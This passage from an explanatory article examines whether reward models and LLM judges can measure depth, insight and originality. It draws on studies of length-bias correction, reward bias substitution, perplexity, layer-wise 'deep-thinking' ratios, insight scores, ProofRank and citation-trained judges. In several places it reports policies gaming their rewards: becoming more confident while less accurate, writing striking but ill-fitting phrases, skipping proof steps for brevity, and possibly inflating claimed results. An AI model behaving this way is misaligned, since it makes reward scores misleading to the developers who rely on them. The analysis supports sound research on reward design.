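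*DynaCF* is more selective. It uses simple rules to strip the winning answer of formatting, wordiness and stock phrases, and checks during training how much this changes the reward model's preference. If the preference weakens or reverses, it must have depended on those features, so the pair counts for less in that training step. The table compares the resulting changes in *RM-Bench* accuracy, in percentage points, with those from patterning and from SteerRM, which suppresses a reward model's internal response to formatting without retraining it. Wang and colleagues quote the SteerRM figures.

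| Method | Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning, overall targets | Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 |
| Patterning, targets by subject | Gemma 2 9B | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 |
| SteerRM | Tulu-3-8B-RM | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 |
| DynaCF | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +3.8 | +8.7 |
| DynaCF | Qwen3-8B | +0.1 | +1.4 | +4.6 |

Patterning and SteerRM roughly match the linear model's predictions. Both raise hard accuracy, lower easy accuracy, and leave normal accuracy about the same. In the *DynaCF* results, however, normal accuracy rose and easy accuracy didn't fall.

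A likely reason is that a neural network can change how it measures substance during training, whereas the linear model's measure is fixed. A reward model learns little from pairs whose winner it can already predict from length. Once length stops predicting the winner, the model has to use something else that does, and if the labels reflect substance, it may learn to measure it better. The gains were uneven. With the smaller model, average accuracy rose by 8.2 points on safety and 5.7 on general knowledge, but only 1.9 on maths and 0.8 on code, where errors are presumably harder to see.

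### When one bias replaces another

Correcting one bias can strengthen another. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested the reward model FsfairX and a version that other researchers had retrained to reduce several biases other than formatting. The original preferred an answer with a list to the same answer without one in 68.5% of pairs. The retrained version preferred the list in 84%, although its preference for bold type fell from 95.5% to 77.5%.

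Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and they looked for it while training Llama 3.2 3B with a recent Skywork reward model and a penalty for every token. The strongest penalty shortened answers as intended, to an average of 170 tokens instead of 204. But the policy's accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became less informative, as the chance that it was more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. None of this happened without the penalty, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change.

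By their account, the policy expressed more confidence to earn the reward it could no longer get through length. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that hedges take up words, so pressure to be brief favors dropping them even if confidence doesn't affect the reward. The rise in confidence was also small compared with the fall in accuracy. Under either explanation, the correction would have looked successful to anyone who checked only length.

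Corrections can also look successful because of how researchers measure them. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method for removing the link between reward and length. Across all the answers in one test set, the method cut the average correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. But when they compared answers to the same question, four of the five reward models now tended to score shorter ones higher, and in three of those four the correlation was stronger than before the correction. The second comparison matters more for training, which optimises a policy's answer to each given question.

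Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of test answers can't always distinguish a good correction from a bad one, even if the researchers know the true quality of every answer. The proof keeps the test, the reward model and the correction the same, and changes only the policy that training starts from. The test scores are then identical, but one policy improves, another improves while acquiring a new bias, and two others get worse. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens in practice. They recommend testing the trained policy as well, and measuring at least its length, confidence and sycophancy. They surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases, and none reported everything needed to rule out substitution.

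A training experiment in *Personalized RewardBench* suggests that the problem also affects trained policies. The researchers trained the same small policy with each of six scalar reward models, and an LLM judge scored how well the results met users' requirements. The least accurate reward model on the test pairs (49–59%, depending on the subject) produced the second-best policy, with an average score of 0.33. A Skywork model with 67–72% accuracy produced a policy that scored 0.14, about the same as before training. The experiment had no penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which makes reward hacking more likely than in normal practice.

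### Does any true signal remain?

The rewording test in *Personalized RewardBench* is some evidence that reward models have learned more than surface features, since rewording changed no scalar model's average accuracy by more than 2.1 points.

Some of the differences that remained after the rewording could still be stylistic. Simple classifiers given only words such as "the" and "of", or only measures such as length and punctuation, identified the preferred answer 61–65% of the time after training on similar pairs. The weaker reward models did no better. Human raters also gave the rejected answers lower marks for general helpfulness (4.3–4.6 out of 5, against 4.9–5.0), so a reward model could often choose correctly without taking into account what the user wanted. But the best scalar model reached 75% on questions about society and culture, which is harder to explain by style alone. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B,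 which did very well on creative writing, scored 65–69% and had no advantage here.

The reward models also did fairly well on *RM-Bench*'s normal pairs before any correction, so they can detect some errors when style is equal. The corrections mostly failed to improve that ability. Better training data seem to help more. The Qwen3-8B model in *DynaCF* scored 76.6% on normal pairs and 49.8% on hard ones after ordinary training on the public HelpSteer3 dataset. The version in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), trained on 26 million curated pairs, scored 85.7% and 70.1%. Accuracy on easy pairs also rose slightly, so there was no trade-off. The training methods may have differed in other ways, but the nine-point gain on normal pairs is larger than any of the corrections achieved.

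Removing a false signal helps, but it usually teaches the reward model little new about correctness. The exception in *DynaCF* depended on labels that already favoured the better answer. Depth is harder because the labels may be wrong. If raters preferred the generic advice to the retailer over the short answer that questioned the sales figure, reweighting or matching for length would at most teach the reward model to penalise padding, and wouldn't reveal a hidden preference for the better answer.

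The largest improvement in *Personalized RewardBench* came from telling the model what to look for. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right answer 72–76% of the time when it saw only the question and the two answers, and 98–99% of the time when it also saw a list of what the user wanted. The same model had written the answers from those lists, which made them easy to recognise, but the result still shows how much a missing criterion can matter. For the retailer, the corresponding criterion would be something like "notices that keen customers are more likely to install the app", which someone could write only if they already had that insight.

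## Can depth, insight or originality be measured directly?

If developers could compute depth from an answer, or from the process that produced it, they would not need written criteria for each question or raters who notice the better answer. Researchers have tried to measure depth using rare phrasing, activity inside the model, scores from LLM judges and the properties of mathematical proofs.

### Rare phrasing

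One simple measure of originality is how rarely an answer's word sequences occur in other texts. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, calculated this by searching the public training data of two language models. For each word in a phrase, they took the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the data and found how often this word came next. They combined the resulting probabilities into a perplexity:

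perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pN)^(−1/N)

If a language model gives the three words of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the phrase has a perplexity of 10, which means its words were about as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely options. Rarer phrasing has higher perplexity.

Saakyan and colleagues compared this measure with the judgments of 26 professional writers. The writers read 50 passages of fiction from *The New Yorker*, 50 passages by the two models (OLMo and OLMo-2) and, in a small follow-up, ten by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. They judged about half of the expressions in each passage, marking whether each one made sense by itself, whether it fitted its context and whether it seemed novel. An expression counted as creative if it passed all three tests.

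Expert writers judged rare phrases creative more often than common ones, and each standard deviation increase in log perplexity nearly doubled the odds. They marked only about 7% of all expressions as novel, so the rarest quarter of phrases did better than average, but about 91% of the verdicts on those phrases were still negative. A reward for rare phrasing would therefore go mostly to phrases that none of the experts found creative.

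The measure also missed creative uses of ordinary words. A quarter of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which an expert admired for its physical image and foreshadowing. GPT-5's "whisper that embarrassed the chairs" was far rarer but didn't fit its context.

Training a policy to write rare phrases could lead it to write more phrases that don't fit their context. In the human passages, rare phrases fitted their context as often as common ones, but in OLMo-2's passages, the odds of a phrase fitting fell by about 38% with each standard deviation increase in perplexity.

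The experts' verdicts are not a firm standard either. The reported kappa for novelty is 0.78, but this version of kappa sets chance agreement at 50%, so agreement that ordinary phrases are ordinary raises the score a lot. The verdicts on the rarest phrases are more informative. About 9% of those verdicts were positive, yet at least one writer called 21% of the phrases creative. About three writers read each phrase, so most of the phrases that anyone called creative must have been called creative by only one writer.

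LLM judges found some of the same expressions as the expert writers. GPT-5 scored 41 out of 100 at finding expressions the writers had marked as novel, compared with 10 for random selection. The score (F1) combines the share of the judge's choices that were right with the share of the writers' choices that it found. No judge could come close to 100, because the writers often disagreed with each other. GPT-5 scored only 14 at finding expressions that didn't fit their context, compared with 2 for random selection.

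Saakyan and colleagues then tested the judge on a separate set of expert choices between human and AI imitations of famous authors. The number of novel expressions that GPT-5 found per word predicted these choices slightly better than Creativity Index, an existing measure based on rare phrasing. The number of ill-fitting expressions it found didn't predict them. A policy trained on this judge's verdicts could therefore earn reward for striking phrases and lose little of it when they make no sense.

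These results concern phrases in fiction, but a new idea may not need new phrases. The sentence "That figure doesn't show that the app makes anyone spend more" uses common words in a common order. It is useful to the retailer because of what it claims, which a count of word sequences can't detect.

### Activity inside the model

Another approach is to examine how the model produced the text and ignore the wording. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the deep-thinking ratio as a measure of a model's reasoning effort.

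To choose each token, a language model passes its internal state through a stack of layers (36 in one of the models they tested). It normally converts only the last layer's output into probabilities for the next token. The researchers applied the same conversion after every earlier layer, which gives a series of provisional predictions. They measured how far each one was from the final prediction with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

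D = H(average of the two predictions) − average of their separate H values

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, here in bits. D is 0 if the two predictions are identical and 1 if they have no options in common. A token settles at the first layer where D is 0.5 or less, and it counts as a deep-thinking token if it settles in roughly the last 15% of layers (layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model). The deep-thinking ratio is the share of a response's tokens that are deep-thinking tokens.

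Suppose the final prediction gives "13" a probability of 90% and "12" a probability of 10%. If an earlier layer reverses these probabilities, D is 0.53 and the token hasn't settled. If the layer gives "13" 20% and "12" 80%, D is 0.40 and the token counts as settled, even though the layer still gives "12" the higher probability. The test is therefore fairly loose. Words such as "and" tend to settle early, while a number after an equals sign tends to settle late.

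Chen and colleagues compared the deep-thinking ratio with accuracy on competition maths and graduate-level science questions, using eight model configurations. They sorted the responses into five groups by ratio and compared the groups' average accuracy. The correlation averaged 0.69, while the best measure of the model's confidence reached 0.61 and favouring shorter responses reached 0.59. These figures all overstate how well one could predict whether a single response is right, because averaging within five groups hides most of the variation.

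The ratio is still useful for choosing among responses. On one maths test, the researchers sampled 48 responses per question and took a majority vote among the half with the highest ratios. This gave 94.7% accuracy, compared with 92.7% for a vote among all 48, and used about half the compute. They calculated the ratio from only the first 50 tokens, which worked about as well as using the whole response. A response has barely begun its argument by then, so the ratio is unlikely to reflect the idea that solves the problem.

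Length also affects the ratio. In one published example, a correct response had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%, while an incorrect response to the same problem had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%. Despite its lower ratio, the incorrect response contained more than five times as many deep-thinking tokens. When the researchers set GPT-OSS-120B to reason at greater length, its accuracy rose but its ratio fell. They suggest that the ratio may not be comparable between models, or even between settings of the same model.

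The ratio wouldn't measure insight even if it correlated perfectly with accuracy. The retailer's two answers are both correct, so a measure of correctness would score them equally. If the ratio favoured answer B, we couldn't tell why from these tests, because they only recorded whether each response was right. A token may settle late because it depends on a hard inference, or because it belongs to an unfamiliar name. A model trained on many statistics textbooks may easily predict the point about keen customers, even though it is an insight for the retailer.

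### Asking a judge for an insight score

Developers can also ask an LLM judge to score insight directly. This is common in evaluations of AI systems that search the web and write long reports. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), the judge scores each report on four qualities, one of which is "insight/depth". For each task, it decides how much each quality should count and writes its own criteria. It then scores the report together with a reference report, and the final result is

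score = report's total / (report's total + reference's total)

A report with a total of 7 scores 0.47 against a reference with a total of 8. Judging reports against a reference helped because the judge tended to give uniformly high marks to reports it scored alone. However, the judge, the reference reports and the top-ranked system were all based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which might have favoured that system.

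The judge agreed with human experts about which of two reports was better 71.3% of the time on 50 of the tasks, while the experts agreed with one another 68.4% of the time. These figures cover overall quality, so they don't validate the insight score. The published results also suggest that the insight score adds little information, since average scores for insight and comprehensiveness have a correlation of 0.99 across the 16 systems tested. Better systems may really be better at both, but ranking systems by insight gives almost the same order as ranking them by comprehensiveness.

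Other evaluations have similar gaps. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) uses an LLM judge to score insightfulness, but its human evaluators, all co-authors, compared reports on informativeness, coherence and factual accuracy. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) adjusted its judge's prompts until the scores for 120 reports came close to those of experts. In a separate test, the judge ranked sets of three reports in the same order as experts 61% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing, but this test also ranked whole reports.

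*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) gives a much higher figure, 97.5%. Its annotators saw the judge's scores and reasoning and marked whether each was reasonable. An annotator could find both a 6 and an 8 reasonable for the same report, so the figure doesn't show how closely the judge would match scores that people gave independently.

Agreement is easier to get when insight is redefined as something checkable. *DRBench* (2025) counts how many insights from a prepared list appear in a report, and its judge agreed with people on about 91% of 264 such decisions. This works if someone already knows what the report should find, but a better point that isn't on the list gets no credit. *DepthCharge* (Sheppert, 2026) defines depth as how long a model can keep answering increasingly specific factual questions. A model could pass this test on retail apps and still miss a flaw in a retailer's reasoning.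 The method also excludes philosophical opinions and contested subjects because they have no agreed facts to check.

*Insights Generator* (2026) asked twelve experts to rate each of 23 findings that two AI systems had drawn from records of AI agents at work, and the experts hardly agreed. They considered correctness, depth, quality of evidence and usefulness for action. Their agreement was 0.10 on Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like kappa. The average of all twelve ratings had a reliability of 0.60. By the standard formula for averaging raters, this implies a reliability of about 0.11 for one expert, and an average would need 32 experts to reach 0.8. The low agreement may partly reflect a lack of variety in the ratings, which averaged above 4 out of 5.

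The ratings also did not reflect a practical difference between the two systems. Their findings received nearly equal ratings, but people who used the full reports improved an agent by 30.4 percentage points with one system's reports and by 16.2 with the other's.

Results for research ideas are more encouraging. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas on six qualities, including novelty. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another, 0.59 with those of GPT-6 Astra, and only 0.43 with those of a weaker judge, Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-6 Astra matched the experts' level of agreement on novelty and every other quality except soundness. This is the best evidence that a current judge can stand in for an expert on originality, although the sample is small and GPT-6 Astra also generated the ideas. The experts' novelty scores are also estimates, and the experts may share blind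 spots with the judge.

An LLM judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another without detecting anything they miss. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), qualified participants compared pairs of AI-written research reports. They agreed with one another 58% of the time and with the LLM judge 68% of the time. If 70% of participants prefer the same report in each pair, two participants will agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a judge that always picks the more popular report will agree with a participant 70% of the time. The judge may therefore have done little more than predict the popular choice. The study also had only ten pairs, so the true rate of agreement with the judge could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

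Agreement between judges is even weaker evidence. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two LLM judges gave the same verdict on 82% of comparisons between research ideas, while two people did so on 44%. In most of the human disagreements, one person preferred one of the ideas and the other called a tie. The LLM judges may agree because they are both right, or because similar training gave them the same idea of what a good proposal looks like.

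Giving LLM judges a list of qualities to score doesn't necessarily make them more consistent. In *DEER* (2025), five judges agreed less when they scored expert reports on a set of general dimensions (alpha 0.32) than when they judged overall quality (0.46). The judges' scores came closest to those of human experts when the judges also had an expert's guidance on what a non-expert might overlook in the specific task.

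Developers have nevertheless trained models on insight scores. In *An Open and Reproducible Deep Research Agent for Long-Form Question Answering*, Yamada, Ikeda and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 answers to each of 1,000 questions. An LLM judge scored each answer for clarity, insightfulness and, where possible, factuality. The researchers then used DPO to train the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each question over the lowest-scoring one.

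After 56 training steps, insightfulness rose from 6.52 to 7.50 and clarity from 6.71 to 8.18, while factuality, measured on a different scale, rose only from 43.4 to 44.3. The researchers evaluated the trained model with the same judging procedure that produced the training data, and reported no human ratings. The answers may have become more insightful, but the scores could also have risen because the model learned to write answers that this judge rates as insightful, whether or not they are.

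### Proofs with known answers

Mathematics makes the problem easier because researchers can first check that an argument is correct and then compare its other qualities. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, did this with ProofRank, a benchmark of 382 competition problems with known final answers. It compares two models on a problem only if both reached the right answer and gave a complete justification. It has five metrics:

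- Conciseness: how little of the text one could remove without changing the argument.
- Computational ease: how well the proof avoids long calculations and checking case by case.
- Cognitive simplicity: how easy the argument is to follow.
- Diversity: how varied a model's techniques are when it solves the same problem several times.
- Adaptivity: how reliably a model can solve a problem with a technique chosen by the user.

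To measure conciseness, a language model shortens each proof as much as it can while keeping the logic intact. The compressibility ratio is the original word count divided by the shortened word count. A 600-word proof that shrinks to 200 words has a ratio of 3.0, while a 900-word proof of the same result that shrinks to 600 has a ratio of 1.5, so the longer proof counts as more concise. Ratios within 10% of each other count as a tie. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs had an average ratio of 3.5, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's had 1.4.

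An LLM judge compares pairs of proofs for computational ease and cognitive simplicity. To measure diversity, a language model groups up to four correct solutions by technique, and the score is the entropy of the grouping. Four solutions score 0 if they all use the same technique and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two. For adaptivity, another LLM judge checks whether the solution really depends on the requested technique.

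Petrov and colleagues tested the first three metrics against people's comparisons of the same proofs. They scored agreement as 100% for the same verdict, 50% if only one side had a preference, and 0% for opposite preferences. The annotators also compared the proofs on insightfulness and elegance, which ProofRank doesn't measure.

| Quality | Agreement between annotators | Agreement between metric and annotators |
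|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 58.2% | 59.9% |
| Computational ease | 84.8% | 82.1% |
| Cognitive simplicity | 80.7% | 85.3% |
| Insightfulness | 85.1% | not measured |
| Elegance | 83.0% | not measured |

Compressibility has the weakest support of these metrics, although it sounds the most objective. Annotators barely agreed about conciseness because the proofs were wordy in different ways and each annotator noticed different parts. Compressibility still matched their judgments more often than word count, which matched only 42.3% of the time.

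Adaptivity had a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy, which is unsurprising because a solution must be correct to count. The other four metrics had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, and Petrov and colleagues conclude that they measure something other than correctness. That is plausible, but a low correlation isn't evidence that what they measure is valuable, since random scores would have one too. With only 13 models, correlations this small are also hard to distinguish from zero.

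The correctness filter was essential. Without it, the five most accurate models lost rating points in 18 of 20 cases, while the other eight gained in 26 of 32. Step-3.5-Flash gained between 142 and 326 points on each metric because its wrong solutions were often simple, high-level arguments. A wrong proof can be short and easy to follow because it leaves out the hard part. A judge that scores research reports for insight could also favor work that is wrong but easy to follow, and it usually has no final answer to check first.

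Petrov and colleagues also describe approaches that failed. They first had an LLM judge score each proof from 0 to 10 against a rubric. It agreed with the annotators 66.7% of the time on computational ease and 66.1% on cognitive simplicity, which is 15 and 19 percentage points below the pairwise judge. To score a proof on a fixed scale, the judge must decide how much calculation is excessive for that problem, not just which of two proofs has more. Human ratings from 0 to 5 were too noisy to use. The researchers also wanted to include problems that ask for a proof instead of a final answer, but gave up because the strongest checkers were too expensive and cheaper ones were inaccurate or favoured certain models.

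The absence of an insight metric is surprising because annotators agreed about insightfulness more than about any other quality. Insightfulness meant whether a solution introduces ideas or techniques that one could use elsewhere. Petrov and colleagues say they collected these comparisons for analysis only, but they don't explain why in their limitations section or their account of failed attempts. A possible reason is that they deliberately defined their metrics without reference to a particular reader, which is hard to do for insight. The agreement may be slightly overstated. It was 87.0% among the authors, who had discussed the project together, and 81.8% between the authors and an outside annotator, based on just 22 pairs.

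One of their examples shows how people can agree about insight. The problem is to find the largest number of rooks that fit on a 2,025 × 2,025 board if no rook may attack four others. One solution is to count the rooks at the ends of rows and columns and correct for double counting. The other uses the fact that every rook away from the border must have a clear path to the border in at least one direction, so the border square at the end of that path is empty. No two of these rooks can share an empty square, so the total can't exceed the number of border squares, 8,096.

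Both annotators found the second solution more insightful and elegant, but wordier. None of ProofRank's metrics is a good substitute for such a judgment. In the annotators' comparisons, insightfulness correlated only weakly with cognitive simplicity (0.28) and almost not at all with conciseness.

The metrics are also easy to influence. A prompt that strongly asked for brevity raised the typical model's conciseness rating by 1,114 points, enough for its proofs to win about 94% of comparisons with its ordinary ones. The prompt also lowered accuracy by a median of 10.9 percentage points, and by 31.7 for the worst-affected model, because models skipped essential steps. Since a single instruction had this effect, a policy trained to maximise the metric could probably raise its rating and reduce its accuracy even more.

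### What better measurement could fix

Several of these problems are practical. Researchers could check correctness first wherever possible, then have experts compare reports on insight alone, without using fixed scales or seeing the judge's scores. They could also publish the agreement on insight separately. More raters would reduce noise, though paying 32 experts to rate every finding would be expensive.

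The dependence on the reader is a deeper problem, because no score based only on the text can suit both the retailer and a statistician. Specifying the reader helps, because a judge could then estimate whether a point would be new and useful to a shop owner who has never studied statistics. But the judge would need to know what such a person already understands, and the estimate would have to change for the next user. Petrov and colleagues similarly propose collecting separate comparisons from students, teachers and research mathematicians.

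A policy can still exploit the measure when the reader is named. Rare phrases, late-settling tokens and short proofs may accompany insight, but a policy can produce all of them without having any. A correctness check blocks some of these shortcuts, though the retailer's answer A would pass it. Combining several measures would make exploitation harder, but it still wouldn't require an answer to identify what decides the question.

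The lack of ground truth is an even harder problem. If a maths question has a known answer, we can tell when every judge got it wrong, but most claims of insight can't be checked this way. If a judge admires a point that an expert dismisses, the judge may have mistaken jargon for depth, or the expert may have missed something. Asking more experts wouldn't settle the matter if they had all missed the same thing.

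Still, recognising an insight is often much easier than having one. The retailer might never have thought of the objection in answer B, but could see within seconds of reading it that it was a strong one. A reward model might learn to recognise insights it couldn't produce, if its labels came from experts who had worked through each argument or from evidence about which ideas later succeeded.

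## Can later success teach a model which ideas are worth pursuing?

Someone who rates an untested research idea has to guess whether it would work. Developers could instead wait and label each idea by whether the experiment succeeded or whether other researchers built on the result. Persuasive writing can't change the result of an experiment, so surface features should influence these labels less than they influence raters' impressions.

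### Ideas before and after someone tried them

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers to propose one project each on prompting language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas on each of the same topics. Only about 200 per topic were distinct, and the agent submitted those it ranked highest. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell AI proposals from human ones did no better than guessing.

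Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals blind, giving the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. Of the 49 human writers, 37 thought of their ideas on the spot, so the human ideas weren't their writers' best. The AI proposals were also about 30% longer (1,186 words against 902), and the rewriting was meant to keep all their content. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with those for feasibility (0.10).

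For the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. Each researcher chose a topic and received a randomly assigned human or AI idea from it. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper about the results. New reviewers then scored each paper without knowing whether a human or an AI had produced the idea.

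| Score out of 10 | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures, erasing the AI ideas' lead. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores, but with only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, those final differences could be due to chance.

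Some of the fall is probably due to lucky initial scores. The 24 AI ideas started with an average of 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while AI ideas in the 2024 study averaged about 5.5. The 19 human ideas started at 4.83, a little below the 5.10 average for all human ideas. New reviewers would probably have narrowed the gap between the AI and human ideas even without any experiments. But luck explains at most about 0.8 points of the 1.83-point difference between the two falls, even if it accounts for all of both groups' initial differences from the wider averages.

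Changes to the projects explain little of the rest. To save time and money, researchers replaced human evaluation with automatic evaluation in six AI ideas, but excluding those six didn't change the conclusions. Researchers also spent less time on AI ideas (94 hours against 113), though reviewers rated the code equally good.

A more likely reason is that reviewers of a proposal often assumed the method would work. Once they had results, they looked at how well it performed and whether the experiments had proper comparisons. Even the AI ideas' novelty scores fell by a point, although running an experiment doesn't change how new an idea is. Disappointing results may have lowered reviewers' opinion of everything else, much as crowdworkers who disliked an irrelevant answer also marked it down for factual errors.

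The most important result for a reward model is that early ratings were mostly weakly correlated with later ones. For the excitement of AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, so training on reviewers' excitement could favour the wrong AI ideas, although 24 ideas are too few to be confident of that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about the ideas of current models. Reviewers' difficulty in judging untested proposals is less likely to have changed.

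### Citations as labels

The 43 projects took more than 4,000 hours of work, so this method is far too slow for producing training data. Citations are much quicker to collect because researchers have already recorded millions of them. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to train a generative reward model called Scientific Judge.

They started with 2.1 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv up to the end of 2024. Raw citation counts depend heavily on a paper's age and the size of its field, so they paired papers from the same subcategory and a similar date. The paper with more citations counted as the better one. They kept a pair only if

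higher count − lower count ≥ 8, and

(higher count − lower count) / higher count ≥ 0.3

A pair with 20 and 12 citations passes both tests, but a pair with 100 and 80 fails the second. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

The judge reads both papers' titles, abstracts and publication dates, writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. In training, it answers each question eight times, and each answer scores 1 if it names the right paper and 0 otherwise. Citation counts give a question of taste a known answer, so developers can train the judge on it as they would on a maths problem.

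Tong and colleagues count a test answer as correct only if the judge picks the right paper in both presentation orders. Random guessing would score 25%, and always naming the first paper would score 0%. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two model sizes, before and after training.

| Test | 4B: before | 4B: after | 30B: before | 30B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, all fields | 58.1 | 77.3 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
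| Papers from 2025 | 64.7 | 80.9 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Physics, after training only on computer science | 51.8 | 60.6 | 64.4 | 70.9 |
| Maths, after training only on computer science | 71.1 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Biology preprints | 53.1 | 56.3 | 65.0 | 70.6 |
| Peer-review scores | 65.3 | 79.4 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Online attention | 70.5 | 82.6 | 78.1 | 86.3 |

Memory of famous papers doesn't fully explain the judge's success, because training also raised the accuracy of both sizes by 11.9 points on 194 pairs published after the base models' release. But GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without this training, about the same as the larger judge. General training evidently already teaches a strong model much of what predicts citations.

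Less of the judge's skill carried over to new fields. With the larger model, training on computer science alone raised accuracy in physics by 6.5 points, while training on all fields raised it by 16.8. Most of the gain in physics seems to come from learning what physicists cite. The amount of data isn't the main reason for the difference, because the two versions were almost equally accurate on computer science (82.7% and 83.5%). The gains in biology were only five and nine more pairs judged correctly out of 160, so they could be chance.

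The high accuracy on peer-review scores is less impressive than it looks, because Tong and colleagues used only papers from the top and bottom tenth of submissions to a machine-learning conference and removed those on which reviewers disagreed most. The typical gap in scores was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. Reviewers can usually recognise a poor paper, and the NeurIPS committees that disagreed so much had trouble mainly with picking out the best papers.

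The result for online attention can even count against the judge, because that score combines mentions in social media, news, policy documents and similar sources, and measures publicity more than quality. A judge that had learned which topics attract attention would predict both this score and citations well.

One published example fits that reading. The judge correctly favoured a paper on a training algorithm over one on generating training data, reasoning that algorithms stay useful while data pipelines change quickly. This is a sensible way to predict citations, but it doesn't depend on whether the algorithm works.

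### Famous authors and late recognition

Well-known researchers get cited partly because they are well known. The judge never sees their names, but an abstract can still contain clues that the work came from a large laboratory. To control for this, Tong and colleagues built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same quarter and subcategory. They built another 245 pairs with closely matched topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points on both sets.

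So the judge must have learned more than which groups are famous or which topics are popular. But the controls leave other explanations open. Two papers by the same professor can have different co-authors. And neither control matches papers by type, so one of the two might present a dataset or software that people cite because they use it.

Timing is a more serious problem for rewarding original ideas. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) studied about a million articles from 2001 and counted an article as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier article had combined. Novel articles took longer to gain recognition and were less likely to be among the most cited in the first years after publication. They also typically appeared in journals with lower impact factors than expected.

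*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* relies on early citations for its test on new papers. The citation counts date from 22 July 2026, so the papers from 2025 were about seven to nineteen months old. According to an analysis cited in *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets*, three years of citations are enough in biomedicine, but mathematics needs seven. Recognition can take far longer, and a standard example is Charles Sanders Peirce's 1884 note on measuring the success of predictions, which people ignored for many years before citing it heavily.

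However, *Is novel research worth doing?*, which uses submissions to 49 journals, found that novel papers received slightly more citations within a year and conventional ones received fewer. It also warns that short-term counts may understate the eventual impact of novel work. Both findings could be right, because its sample is much narrower than the 2001 sample, which covered all disciplines.

More data could average out random delays in recognition, but if novel papers in particular are recognized late, the labels are biased against novelty and a larger dataset has the same bias. Using only older papers would reduce the problem, but it would teach the judge what was worth pursuing a decade ago. Some good ideas would still be overlooked for reasons unrelated to their quality. *Delayed Recognition* lists suggested causes that include poor communication, too little promotion and the author's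 low position in the scientific hierarchy.

### An idea generator trained on the judge

Tong and colleagues also used the smaller judge to train Scientific Thinker, a policy that proposes research ideas. The policy reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes eight follow-up ideas, each as a title and abstract. The judge compares every pair, and an idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. An idea that beats five of the other seven earns 5/7.

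GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro compared ideas from before and after training, and a majority vote decided which was better. With the larger policy, the trained version's idea won for 81.5% of 200 papers from the training period and 83.0% of 200 later ones.

This evaluation is only partly independent of the judge. The three evaluators come from other developers and played no part in the training, so they should catch faults that only the small judge misses. But they received the same prompt that the judge used as a reward model, with instructions to choose which of two papers has more citations, assuming both appeared at the same time. No human experts reviewed the ideas, and nobody tried them out.

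Tong and colleagues defend the vote by noting that it picks the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. That is weaker support than it seems, because real abstracts describe completed work and the policy can write abstracts for work that nobody has done. Training rewards the policy for whatever makes its abstracts resemble those of highly cited papers, and claiming strong results would be one way to do that.

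To separate the effect of citations from the effect of training against a language model's judgments, they also trained the same policy against the small model before it had learned anything from citations. The policy's ideas still won 73.0% of comparisons, and 70.5% on the later papers. Since equal policies would each win half, most of the improvement didn't depend on the citation data. The data added another 8.5 and 12.5 points respectively, which might reflect better ideas or more citable abstracts. The experience with the 43 projects is a reason to want results before deciding which.

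### Running the experiment

In some areas of AI research, a computer can test an idea within hours. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns written ideas into code and runs them. They trained a 30-billion-parameter policy to propose ideas, using each idea's experimental result as the reward. An idea that failed to run earned zero.

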